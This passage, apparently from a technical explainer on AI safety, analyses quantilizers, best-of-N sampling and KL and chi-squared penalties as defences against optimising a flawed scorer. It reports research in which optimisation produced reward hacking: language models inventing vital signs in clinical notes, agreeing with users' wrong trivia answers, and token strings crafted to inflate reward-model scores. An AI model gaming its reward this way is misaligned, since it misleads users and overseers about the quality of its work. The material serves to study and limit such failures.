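If the hidden reward is never above zero, it equals minus the overestimate, and Carey's guarantee is the same as the k/p guarantee. This is true of Video Pinball, where the hidden reward is a penalty for trapping the ball between the bumpers. In such cases, quantilizing has the best worst-case result, provided the operators choose p well. If stricter selection barely raises the score, the best p is 1, which is plain imitation.

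Carey also covers hidden rewards that can be positive, up to a ceiling b. The deduction then grows from k/p to k/p + b(1 − p)/p, because hidden gains may offset hidden losses and make the demonstrators' average look acceptable, while selection can discard the gains and keep the losses. With k = 0.02 and p = 0.1, a ceiling of only 0.01 raises the deduction from 0.2 to 0.29.

The advice reverses if the hidden reward has a floor, meaning that no action can be worse than its score by more than b. The action with the highest score is then guaranteed to be worth at least that score minus b. A quantilizer must also subtract b, because all the hidden gains may belong to actions it discards, and it starts from a lower average score. Suppose the best action scores 1, the top tenth averages 0.95, the demonstrators average 0.5, and k is 0.02. With b = 0.3, maximizing guarantees 0.7, quantilizing 0.65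 and imitating 0.48. With b = 0.6, maximizing guarantees 0.4, quantilizing 0.35 and imitating still 0.48. Quantilizing is not the best choice in either case, but operators will find it hard to justify a floor for an agent that can do damage on a very large scale.

If hidden losses and gains can both be arbitrarily large, only imitation has a guarantee. Any other method must take some action more often than the demonstrators do and another less often. An adversary can give the first action a huge hidden loss and the second a huge hidden gain, balanced so that the demonstrators average zero. The method then incurs more of the loss and receives less of the gain than they do, and the adversary can make the shortfall as large as it likes.

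This is consistent with the cost bound, which applies only to losses. In the adversary's construction, the demonstrators also have huge losses, but equal gains offset them. The quantilizer's expected loss is still at most 1/p times the demonstrators' expected loss. Carey's condition limits only the demonstrators' net result, which can be zero however large their losses are.

### Ordinary actions with large effects

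Taylor worried that everyday human behaviour might resemble the adversary's construction. Suppose half of a trader's deals gain 1,000 and the other half lose 1,000. The trader breaks even on average, but the base cost, which counts only losses, is 500.

If a bad scorer ranks the losing deals first, a quantilizer with p = 0.5 keeps only those. Its expected cost is 1,000, which is twice the base cost and the most the bound allows, but the net result falls from 0 to −1,000. Even with milder selection, at p = 0.8, the quantilizer keeps all the losing deals and only some of the profitable ones, and it loses 250 per deal on average. Carey's formula gives the same two net results when k is 0 and the ceiling on hidden gains is 1,000.

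MIRI lists as a known weakness that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Long chains of consequences could put many everyday actions in that category. Leaving home a minute later might cause or prevent a fatal accident, but people can't tell which, so by human forecasts the choice hardly matters. A far more capable forecaster might be able to tell, and by its forecasts ordinary behaviour would have a high base cost and an equally high benefit. The bound would limit how much the cost grows, but nothing would preserve the benefit.

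Selection does this damage only if high scores are associated with bad effects. If the scorer's ranking were unrelated to profit, selection would keep the same share of gains as of losses, and the trader's quantilizer would still break even on average. With an accurate scorer, it would keep only the gains. A scorer is dangerous if it rewards something associated with losses, such as the number of deals closed in a day when hasty deals tend to go wrong.

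Operators can see whether they face this problem by recording losses separately instead of subtracting them from gains. Gains and losses may be almost equal in size for a trader, but they are unlikely to be similar on a railway, because no ordinary decision by a signaller does as much good as a collision does harm.

Taylor suggests a variant called targeted-impact quantilization, which requires low impact only in a restricted domain. For the trading system, the operators might count only damage to the stability of the market. Ordinary deals do almost no such damage, so the base cost would be low even though the deals involve large sums. The bound would then limit how much more often the system crashes the market than human traders do, but whether it makes money on ordinary deals would still depend on the scorer.

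## How much usefulness does a bad scorer cost?

A scorer's errors affect a quantilizer only if they change which actions it keeps. Among those, the quantilizer draws in proportion to base probability and ignores the scores. Suppose a company keeps the top 100 of 1,000 recorded demonstrations. Shuffling the ranking within the top 100, or within the other 900, doesn't change any demonstration's chance of selection. Shuffling the top 100 could change a maximizer's choice, because a maximizer picks the highest-ranked demonstration. Multiplying every score by a million, or taking logarithms of positive scores, doesn't affect the quantilizer either, because the order stays the same.

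Errors that move a demonstration across the cut-off reduce usefulness. The loss depends on the gap in true value between the demonstrations wrongly kept and the ones they displaced. If 20 of the 100 kept demonstrations are there by mistake, and the ones they displaced are worth 0.05 more on average, the quantilizer loses 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. If the gap is 0.9, it loses 0.18. A fairly accurate scorer makes mostly mistakes that lose little usefulness, because it confuses demonstrations just above the cut-off with ones of similar value just below.

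### The gain formula

Plant and animal breeders have a formula for the benefit of selecting by an imperfect score. They can't observe an animal's genetic merit directly, so they rank candidates by an index of measurable traits and breed from the top fraction. Cerón-Rojas and Crossa (2020), in *Expectation and variance of the estimator of the maximized selection response*, give the expected improvement, which in the notation used here is:

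$$\text{gain} \;=\; r \cdot i(p) \cdot \sigma_V$$

The gain is how far the kept actions' average true value exceeds the base distribution's average. The correlation between score and true value is r, and σ<sub>V</sub> is the standard deviation of true value, both measured over the base distribution. The selection intensity, i(p), is how many standard deviations the kept actions' average score is above the mean score. If scores follow a normal curve, i(p) is the height of the curve at the cut-off divided by p, which gives 0.80 for the top half, 1.75 for the top tenth and 2.67 for the top hundredth.

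The formula assumes that score and true value are jointly normal. An action whose score is u standard deviations above the mean then has, on average, a true value r × u standard deviations above the mean. Averaging over the kept actions replaces u with i(p). The table gives the gain in standard deviations of true value:

| Correlation (r) | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 1.58 | 2.40 |
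| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 1.33 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | −0.40 | −0.88 | −1.33 |

If the scorer's ratings have no correlation with true value, the quantilizer performs the same as its base distribution at every p. At p = 0.1, the operators have still accepted a cost bound ten times the base cost, so they would do better to imitate the base distribution. If the correlation is negative, the quantilizer performs worse than its base distribution, and lowering p makes it worse still.

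Even with a good scorer, stricter selection has quickly diminishing returns. Going from the top tenth to the top hundredth raises the gain by about half but multiplies the cost bound by ten. Improving the scorer is a safer way to get the same gain. Keeping the top 17% with a correlation of 0.9 is as useful as keeping the top 1% with a correlation of 0.5, but the cost bound is about 6 times the base cost instead of 100 times.

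Breeders have assumed normality since the first selection indices, as Cerón‐Rojas and Crossa (2022) explain in *The statistical theory of linear selection indices from phenotypic to genomic selection*. Part of this assumption can sometimes be checked. *Simulation of sugar kelp (Saccharina latissima) breeding* compares the theoretical intensities, including 1.75 for the top 10%, with those in its simulated populations and finds them similar. But this comparison confirms only i(p). The formula also holds only if the relation between score and true value stays the same at the highest scores, and Goodharting is a breakdown of that relation.

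### What a correlation leaves open

A correlation summarizes the whole base distribution, so it can be high even if the scorer fails on the small part that the quantilizer keeps. To see how much room this leaves, divide each action's true value into the part that its score predicts and a remainder. In standard deviations of true value, the remainder has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). Under joint normality it averages zero at every score, but a correlation alone doesn't require that. In the worst case, the remainder is as negative as possible among the kept actions, and the gain in standard deviations falls to:

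$$r\,i(p) \;-\; \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}-i(p)^2}$$

This version still assumes that scores follow a normal curve, but true values can have any distribution. For a correlation of 0.9, the two calculations compare as follows:

| Top fraction (p) | Gain if jointly normal | Worst-case gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| 0.2 | 1.26 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 1.58 | 0.52 |
| 0.05 | 1.86 | 0.18 |
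| 0.01 | 2.40 | −1.78 |

The worst-case gain peaks near p = 0.2. Once p falls below about 0.04, a correlation of 0.9 no longer guarantees that the quantilizer does better than its base distribution.

Methods that take the single best-scored option have an even weaker guarantee. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) calculates how much true performance such a method could lose, given its evaluator's published correlation. With fifteen or more options, a correlation of 0.9 guarantees nothing, because some evaluator with that correlation would cause the largest possible loss. In four large audits, including one of reward models choosing among 32 answers to a question, 766 of 798 correlations were too low to guarantee anything.

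Ordinary errors do far less damage than these worst cases. When Viola added small random errors to real performance tables, the largest loss that the correlation allowed was 31 to 180 times the actual average loss. Viola recommends that researchers also report a statistic based on the true gap between options that the evaluator puts in the wrong order. This statistic is more informative for a quantilizer too, because the size of these gaps determines how much usefulness is lost when an error moves an option across the cut-off.

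### A scoring bug

Suppose 20 of the company's 1,000 demonstrations exploit a bug in the scorer, so they receive the highest scores but have a true value of 0. The scorer ranks the other 980 perfectly, and their true values are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

| Top fraction (p) | Share of kept demonstrations that exploit the bug | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.72 |
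| 0.2 | 10% | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.77 |
| 0.05 | 40% | 0.59 |
| 0.02 | 100% | 0 |

Stricter selection helps until p falls to 0.2, because it removes mediocre demonstrations faster than it concentrates the exploits. Lowering p further reduces usefulness, and at p = 0.02 the exploits fill all 20 places and the quantilizer is worse than plain imitation. If exploiting the bug also does harm, lowering p this far makes the system both less useful and less safe. The cost bound still holds in every row, since the share of exploits is exactly 2% divided by p.

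If the exploits score the same as the best honest demonstration, the overall correlation between score and true value is 0.89. For p = 0.02, the gain formula predicts a true value 2.1 standard deviations above average, but the actual value is 1.7 standard deviations below average.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, produced a similar effect in language models. They trained a model to write clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, using a second model to judge how complete each note was. The judge rewarded recorded vital signs, so it overrated notes with invented ones. The researchers had another model revise the judge's instructions using eight labelled notes, but these were typical notes, which rarely contain invented vital signs. Training against the revised judge raised the share of notes with three or more invented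 vital signs from 1.6% to 19.8% and lowered quality, as scored by a stronger reference model, from 0.651 to 0.563.

In their other experiment, a model answered trivia questions after the user had suggested a wrong answer. Its error rate rose from 3.1% to 37.7% after optimization against a judge that favoured agreeing with the user. Error rates rose about twelvefold in both experiments, neither of which used a quantilizer. A quantilizer could produce an increase that large only if p were about 0.08 or smaller.

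### How learned scorers behave at the top

A bug that always earns top marks is an extreme case. Selecting for high scores can also favour bad actions when their scores vary more than those of good ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, tested six leading reward models on maths and programming problems, with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more. When both groups' scores are normally distributed and follow this pattern, picking the top-scoring answer from larger and larger samples helps at first but eventually favours incorrect answers.

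For example, suppose half of all answers are correct. Correct answers have an average score of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, while wrong answers have an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. Keeping the top 38% of answers by score raises the share that are correct from 50% to 66%. That share falls to 58% in the top 6%, 50% in the top 2.3%, and about a quarter in the top 0.3%.

Learned scorers are also worse at comparing two good answers than two poor ones. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied scorers that grade answers against a checklist written by a language model. These scorers agreed with a reference judge on 66.2% of pairs of answers from a weak model, but on only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger model. Ties counted as disagreements, and good answers often satisfy the same checklist items. Refining the checklists by comparing excellent answers raised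 agreement on the stronger model's pairs to 49.2%.

This weakness matters less for a quantilizer if the scorer confuses only actions above the cut-off. Suppose true values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the scorer is right except that it reverses the order of the top tenth. At p = 0.1, the quantilizer's average true value is 0.95, the same as with a perfect scorer. At p = 0.05, it is 0.925 instead of 0.975. A maximizer chooses the worst action in the top tenth, which has a true value of 0.9. Zhang and colleagues prove that errors among the best answers are especially damaging when training weights answers by an exponential function of their score, because such training keeps favouring higher scores within the top group.

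Whether true value keeps rising as p shrinks depends on the extremes of the scorer's error. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) treats selection as keeping everything that scores above a threshold, which is what a quantilizer does. If true value and error are both normally distributed, and true value varies more than the error, the average true value of the kept actions rises without limit as the threshold rises. The correlation between score and true value among the kept actions falls towards zero at the same time, so a scorer can look useless on those actions even though it selected them well.

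They also construct an example in which errors are heavy-tailed (extreme values are much more common than under a normal curve) and the largest errors tend to go with the lowest true values. In this example, stricter selection drives the average true value to its minimum.

Optimizing against a scorer can also do damage when its errors are light-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) tested reward models and found that they were light-tailed. Its theory predicts that light-tailed errors do no such damage if they are independent of true value, yet earlier experiments had found that optimizing against small reward models eventually reduced quality. The paper attributes this to errors that depend on true value. For instance, if large errors occur only among mediocre actions, the highest scores will go mostly to mediocre actions, even though the scorer is right on average about actions of every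 quality.

Filtering demonstrations for a robot gives a more direct measure of lost usefulness. Bedi (2026), in *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, simulated a robot arm that picks up an object and carries it to a goal. In 40% of the demonstrations, the gripper opened too early and dropped the object. Bedi ranked the demonstrations with seven different scorers, trained a network on 150 from each scorer's kept set, and measured how often it completed the task:

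| Training demonstrations | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 36.0% |
| Filtered by smoothness of movement | 27.3% |
| Filtered by the best scorer | 48.0% |
| Clean demonstrations only | 62.7% |

The best scorer compared each demonstration's path with its nearest neighbours and recovered less than half of the possible improvement. The smoothness scorer was negatively correlated with quality, ranking a faulty demonstration above a clean one about three times out of four. Filtering by smoothness clearly didn't help, although the drop below the unfiltered rate is within the variation between the three training runs.

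A scorer can also detect one kind of fault well and another poorly. In a second test, Bedi used faults such as shaky movements and recordings that stopped early. A general outlier detector separated the faulty demonstrations almost perfectly from the clean ones, and filtering with it raised the success rate from 55.3% to 71.3%, close to the 72.0% for clean data. The same detector was barely better than chance on the dropped objects. This may be why *Learning from the Best* (Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui, 2026) finds smoothness a useful measure of quality, especially in noisy data, since smoothness can detect an unsteady operator, though not a smooth movement that drops the object.

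### Choosing the cut-off

With the scoring bug, a cut-off of p = 0.5 is too loose, and the quantilizer often picks mediocre demonstrations. A cut-off of p = 0.05 is too strict, and 40% of the kept actions are exploits. Most kept actions are good in a range between these two values. But no such range exists if the only way to get a high score is to do something bad. In that case, the operators should replace the scorer or set p = 1.

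They can tell these situations apart by measuring the true value of a sample of the kept actions at several cut-offs, starting at p = 1 and moving down. If the average rises and then falls, the best cut-off is near the peak. If it falls from the start, the scorer is bad everywhere. The sample has to come from the kept actions. Fifty demonstrations chosen at random from all 1,000 have a 35% chance of including none of the 20 exploits, whereas fifty from the top 100 would include ten on average.

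Dandapanthula and colleagues found the same advantage when they corrected their trivia judge. The error rate after optimization was still above 33% when they used 256 labels on the model's ordinary answers, but fell to 2.1% when they used the same number on answers sampled to cover what optimization might favour.

Yano and colleagues propose a method that needs no labels. It fits two normal curves to the scores of the answers so far and assumes that the curve with the higher mean represents the correct ones. If the other curve is wider, the method estimates when wrong answers will begin to get the highest scores and stops generating answers. This improved accuracy when generating more answers had been lowering it. But the assumption fails if wrong answers score higher on average, and the scores alone would not reveal this.

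Another way to avoid mediocre actions is to keep every action whose score is within 5% of the best score. This adapts to the number of good actions, but it gives up the quantilizer's main advantages. Rescaling the scores changes the selection, and a single overrated action can score so high that no other action qualifies. The agent then always takes that action, and if humans take it once in a million attempts, the reweighting factor is a million.

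### Discarding the highest scores

If the scorer's worst errors are among the highest-scored actions, it seems natural to discard those too. A quantilizer could skip the best-scored 2% and draw from the next 10%, and its cost bound would still be ten times the base cost.

With the scoring bug, skipping the top 2% removes all 20 exploits and raises the average true value from 0.77 to 0.95. Skipping only 1% would leave ten exploits among the 100 kept demonstrations, for an average of 0.86. If the scorer had no bug, the operators would give up only about 14% of the gain by skipping the top 2%, because under the normal model the band between the top 2% and the top 12% has a selection intensity of 1.52 instead of 1.75.

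To use this precaution, operators need to know where the scorer's errors are. If the overrated actions are ranked 21 to 40, skipping the first 20 removes good demonstrations and keeps every bad one. The standard quantilizer does not require this knowledge. When operators know only the scorer's average error, the k/p deduction is the same for every band of width p, so the top band, which has the highest average score, has the best guarantee.

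Gillen's 2023 proposal for choosing p replaces that assumption with a more detailed one. The scorer gives each action a probability distribution over its possible true values instead of a single number. The operators test how well these distributions fit on average over the base distribution, then find the selection with the highest worst-case true value consistent with the test. An action with a wide distribution can have a true value far below its estimate without making the fit much worse, so an adversary puts the errors there first. If the actions with the highest estimates are also the least certain, the best selection makes them less likely or excludes them. In Gillen's simulated examples, the best selection is sometimes an ordinary quantilizer and sometimes one that excludes the actions with the highest estimates.

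Operators who knew the exact distributions of true value and error could calculate which score has the highest expected true value. They would then have no reason to randomize and could always take an action with that score. But a small mistake about how often extreme errors occur can greatly change the result of that calculation, and always taking one action removes the cap on that action's reweighting factor.

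## Which other selection methods share this protection?

A selection method protects against a bad scorer as a quantilizer does if its reweighting factors have a cap that does not depend on the scorer. One way to check for such a cap is to give a single rare action the highest possible score and calculate how much more likely the action is under the method than under the base distribution.

### Best-of-N sampling

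Best-of-N sampling, which keeps only the highest-scored of N draws, shares this protection. It is the k = 1 case of the finite-sample argument, so its expected cost is at most N times that of the base distribution for any scorer.

Best-of-N also can't return anything that the base distribution would never produce. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that the chance of best-of-N finding a rare exploit depends on the exploit's base probability and the number of draws.

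Best-of-10 and a quantilizer with p = 0.1 have the same cap of 10, but the quantilizer multiplies the probability of every action it keeps by 10, whereas best-of-10 comes close to that factor only for the very best-scored actions. At the 90th percentile, the factor for best-of-10 is already down to 3.9, and in 35% of cases none of the ten draws is in the top tenth. Best-of-10 therefore has a lower average score and less worst-case harm. If 10% of base actions are harmful and the scorer puts them all at the top, best-of-10 takes a harmful action 65% of the time and the quantilizer takes one every time, though this difference almost disappears when harms are rare.

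### What scorer errors cost best-of-N

In the earlier example, a bug in the company's scorer gives top marks to the 2% of demonstrations that exploit it, although they are worth nothing. Best-of-N picks an exploit whenever at least one of its N draws is one. Its average true value rises from 0.49 at N = 1 to 0.76 at N = 7, then falls to 0.64 at N = 20 and 0.13 at N = 100. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this turning point the hacking threshold. The best quantilizer in the same example, with p = 0.2, averages 0.82.

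Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, calculate how bad the decline can get for a language model answering a prompt. They assume that scores and true rewards both lie between 0 and a known maximum R, and that the scorer's root-mean-square error over the base model's answers is s. They compare best-of-N with some better policy whose average reweighting factor, relative to the base model, is C. Once N is large enough, the expected true reward falls short of that policy's by at most a constant multiple of:

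$$\frac{R\,C\,\ln(R/s)}{N} \;+\; s\sqrt{N}$$

As N grows, the first term shrinks because a larger batch is more likely to contain an answer as good as the better policy's, and the second term grows because the batch is also more likely to contain a badly overrated answer. The second term has the same form as the deduction of s/√p for a quantilizer, with p = 1/N. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and s is 0.01, the second term reaches 1 at N = 10,000, and the bound no longer guarantees anything.

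Huang and colleagues also prove that the loss can be about as large as the second term. For any N above a small constant, they construct a case in which it is about s√N, up to logarithmic factors. Even with the best choice of N, the loss can be proportional to s<sup>2/3</sup>, while the best possible method would achieve a loss proportional to s. For s = 0.001, ignoring constants, that is 0.01 instead of 0.001. The gap mostly closes if the better policy's largest reweighting factor is small as well as its average one, as happens when answers are either right or wrong and the better policy picks evenly among the right ones.

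The decline does not show in the scorer's own ratings. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) notes that the scorer rates the best-of-N answer above a random base answer with probability N/(N + 1), which keeps rising towards 1 as N increases, while the true loss grows.

Huang and colleagues' remedy is to weight each answer by how far its score exceeds a threshold λ:

$$Q(a) \;=\; \gamma(a)\,\max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{U(a)-\lambda}{\beta}\Big)$$

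The threshold is whatever value makes the probabilities add up to 1. This distribution maximizes the expected score minus a penalty on the χ² divergence, with the penalty's strength set by β. For scores between 0 and R, no reweighting factor can exceed 1 + R/β, so the cap is 11 when R = 1 and β = 0.1. Unlike a quantilizer's cap, this one depends on the range of the scores. If an error could push one score to 100, operators would have to clip it to the agreed range.

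In practice, the algorithm estimates λ from a batch of N answers, then goes through them and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. Increasing N makes this approximation more accurate without making the selection stricter, so the guarantee doesn't weaken.

Huang and colleagues tested their method with a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, and 8,192 answers per question. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, best-of-N with the weakest of four scorers lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with the base model, while their method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest scorer, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and their method by 12.4%. Many of the differences across the three tasks were not statistically significant, and the results favoured their method by using the best β for each comparison.

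In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) question whether policies should be judged by the numerical value of their reward, which may mean little because people usually judge chatbot answers by comparing pairs. Sriraman and Block instead measure a policy by its win rate, the share of comparisons in which its answer beats one from the base model. They measure the scorer by how often it picks the wrong winner between two base-model answers. On these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible, although it still gets worse when N is too large.

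To stop that decline, Sriraman and Block penalize any probability above M times its base value. The best policy under this penalty is a quantilizer with p = 1/M, which draws from the top 1/M of the base distribution. Operators can approximate it with the finite-sample procedure by keeping the top N/M of N answers, so the cap stays at M however large N is. The guarantee multiplies the scorer's pairwise error by M, just as the k/p deduction multiplies k by M. They also prove that the χ² method's shortfall in win rate can be any multiple of their own method's.

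### Pessimistic scoring

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) keeps best-of-N but corrects the scorer by subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that looks unusual. The method trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, so its error indicates how far an answer is from the material on which the reward model's scores are reliable.

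They trained this network only on GSM8K questions and tested it on two other sets as well. The table gives peak accuracy, followed by accuracy at N = 512:

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

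On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model altogether worked best. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong explanation in the wrong format first among 1,000 answers, and the penalty moved it down to 996th.

Yu and colleagues consider the χ² method too conservative because it penalizes all unusual answers equally, including good ones. Their own penalty has a theoretical guarantee only in a simplified linear setting. The cost bound applies to the adjusted score as it would to any other scorer, so selection can still multiply the probability of a disaster by at most N. At N = 512, a one-in-a-million disaster could therefore become a one-in-2,000 disaster if the penalty did not lower its score.

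### Exponential weighting and KL penalties

Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. To keep the trained model close to the base model, they usually subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,\gamma) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim Q}\Big[\ln\frac{Q(a)}{\gamma(a)}\Big]$$

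This is the average logarithm of the reweighting factor, taken over the actions that the new policy chooses. If β is again the strength of the penalty, the best policy weights each action by the exponential of its score:

$$Q(a) \;\propto\; \gamma(a)\,e^{\,U(a)/\beta}$$

If two outputs are equally likely under the base model, the ratio of their new probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores. *GARDO* (2025) notes that the worse output therefore becomes the more likely of the two if the scorer gives it a higher score.

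Exponential weighting has no limit, valid for every scorer, on how much it can raise an outcome's probability. Suppose the scorer gives 1 to a one-in-a-million disaster and 0 to everything else. With β = 0.1, the disaster's probability rises to 2.2%. If the scorer gives it 2 instead of 1, the probability rises to 99.8%. With a quantilizer at p = 0.1, the probability rises only to one in 100,000 in both cases.

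Clipping the scores creates a cap, but it is very high. For scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the cap is e<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000, compared with 11 for a χ² penalty of the same strength. Huang and colleagues also point out that simulating the exponential policy by accepting and rejecting base answers takes a number of draws that grows exponentially with R/β.

Limiting the number of draws restores a low cap. Soft best-of-N draws N answers and picks one with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. No draw can have more than a 100% chance of being picked, so the cap is N, as in ordinary best-of-N. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) found that this softer choice reduces the damage from over-optimizing a scorer, especially a poor one.

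KL penalties are useful in practice even without a cap. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports experiments in which policies trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one. It also reports that a deliberately pessimistic reward model makes the penalty unnecessary. But a policy trained without the penalty has no limit on its reweighting factors, so protection depends entirely on the pessimistic scores being right.

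### Heavy-tailed errors

In 2024, *Catastrophic Goodhart* proved that a KL penalty can fail completely when scores are heavy-tailed. For any such distribution of base scores, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence from the base arbitrarily close to zero.

A policy can raise its average score with little KL divergence from the base model by copying that model almost all the time and very occasionally producing an output with an enormous score. Suppose base scores exceed t with probability 1/t³, so that one in a billion exceeds 1,000. A policy that raises the share of such scores to 1% adds about 15 to the average score, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). If the policy instead produces scores above a million once in 100,000 outputs, it still adds about 15, but the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. If those scores are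 errors, the average true value hardly changes from the base model's.

The reweighting factors in these two cases are 10 million and 10 trillion. With a cap of 10, a policy could raise the share of scores above 1,000 from one in a billion to at most one in 100 million, which would add about 0.00001 to the average.

The two reward models that *Catastrophic Goodhart* found to be light-tailed had 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Random sampling rarely reaches extreme scores, so the researchers also searched for strings of text that the larger model overrated. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. But the base model was so unlikely to produce it that using it 1% of the time would add 13.4 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. This agreed with their results from random sampling, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings.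 They concluded that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF had worked as well as it had.

Quantilizers can also lose their usefulness. The same paper proves that if errors are heavy-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has much lighter tails, then as the score threshold rises, the average true value of the actions above it approaches the average for the base distribution. The same happens to a quantilizer as p goes to zero.

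### Equal divergence, unequal risk

A quantilizer with p = 0.1 multiplies every action it keeps by 10, so its KL divergence from the base is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. Its χ² divergence, the average squared reweighting factor minus 1, is 9. Other policies with the same divergences can make a rare event far more common:

| Limit on the policy | One-in-a-million event | One-in-a-billion event |
|---|---|---|
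| No reweighting factor above 10 | 0.001% | 0.000001% |
| χ² divergence of 9 | 0.3% | 0.01% |
| KL divergence of 2.3 nats | 20% | 13% |

To find the KL figures, let q be the event's new probability and e its base probability, and keep the relative probabilities within the event and outside it unchanged. The divergence is q ln(q/e) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − e)), which equals 2.3 when q = 0.20 and e is one in a million. The event's probability increases by a factor of 200,000, but the logarithm of that factor is only 12.2 and has a weight of only q = 0.20 in the divergence. Exponential weighting produces this result with β = 0.08 if the scorer gives the event 1 and everything else 0.

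A limit of 9 on the χ² divergence lets the event's probability rise from e to about 3√e. This restricts rare events much more tightly than a KL limit does, but still lets a one-in-a-million event become about 3,000 times as likely. The cap of 1 + R/β still holds when β and the range of the scores are fixed, but it changes if developers adjust β to reach a target divergence.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use a family of measures that connects these limits. The Rényi divergence of order α is:

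$$D_\alpha(Q\,\|\,\gamma) \;=\; \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\,\ln\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\gamma}\Big[\Big(\frac{Q(a)}{\gamma(a)}\Big)^{\alpha}\Big]$$

The Rényi divergence of order α becomes the KL divergence as α approaches 1, equals ln(1 + χ²) at α = 2, and becomes the logarithm of the largest reweighting factor as α goes to infinity. For a quantilizer with p = 0.1, it is 2.3 at every order. With a limit of 2.3 at order 4, a policy could raise the probability of the one-in-a-million event to about 0.018%, which is between the quantilizer's figure and the χ² figure.

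Under a limit on the Rényi divergence of order α, the policy with the highest expected score weights each action by the amount its score exceeds a threshold, raised to the power 1/(α − 1). When α = 2, the weights increase linearly with the score above the threshold, as in Huang and colleagues' remedy. As α goes to infinity, the power goes to zero, so every action above the threshold gets the same weight and the policy becomes a quantilizer.

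Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that a limit at any order above 1 keeps the average score bounded, even for a class of heavy-tailed scores where a KL limit fails. Best-of-N has a similar guarantee, with a bound that grows only as a power of ln N. Open reward models usually look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so the researchers artificially made the tails heavier in one experiment and attacked a reward model with token strings in another. In both, higher-order penalties kept the training scores closer to those of a better reward model than a KL penalty did. The theorems limit how far the score can be inflated but do not guarantee that true value improves.

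### When operators know only a correlation

The χ² penalty in *Correlated Proxies* applies to the training of a policy on a single proxy score. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead consider every true reward that has correlation r with the score under the base policy, and train the policy against the worst of them. Measured in standard deviations under the base policy, the true improvement is at least:

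$$r\,u \;-\; \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-u^2}$$

Here u is how far the policy raises the average score. For a quantilizer, χ² is 1/p − 1 and u is the selection intensity i(p). These values give the worst-case gain from a correlation calculated earlier.

By the same formula, if scores follow a normal curve and r is 0.9, best-of-10 guarantees a gain of 0.78, a quantilizer with p = 0.1 guarantees 0.52, and a quantilizer with the best choice of p guarantees 0.64. Best-of-10 does better than the p = 0.1 quantilizer because its reweighting factors rise gradually with the score instead of jumping from 0 to 10, so its χ² divergence is 4.3 instead of 9. A quantilizer is the best choice when operators know only the scorer's average error, but not when they know its correlation with true reward. For harms unrelated to that reward, best-of-10 and the p = 0.1 quantilizer still have the same cap of 10.

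Liu and colleagues tested their method on simulated traffic, pandemic control, blood-glucose management and tomato watering, as well as on a language model. The method had better worst-case results than *Correlated Proxies* and remained competitive on true reward. Operators still have to choose r, and the values that worked best in these tests ranged from 0.3 to 0.9.

Their guarantee applies only to policies that stay within situations the base policy visits. Elsewhere, the correlation places no restriction on the true reward, which could be arbitrarily bad. The χ² penalty is infinite there, which should keep the policy out, but training requires estimating reweighting factors with a neural network. Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with the earlier method still entered such situations because that network had not trained for long enough. Longer training reduced these visits,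 and the researchers excluded trajectories containing those visits when they calculated worst-case results. A quantilizer or best-of-N sampler that filters complete courses of action drawn from the base policy doesn't need this estimate, because every candidate is something the base policy has done.

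## What if the base distribution is unsafe, or only a learned copy of a safe one?

The cost bound is the base cost multiplied by 1/p. Since p is at most 1, the bound is never lower than the base cost. Operators who want a stronger guarantee without giving up selection therefore need a safer base distribution.

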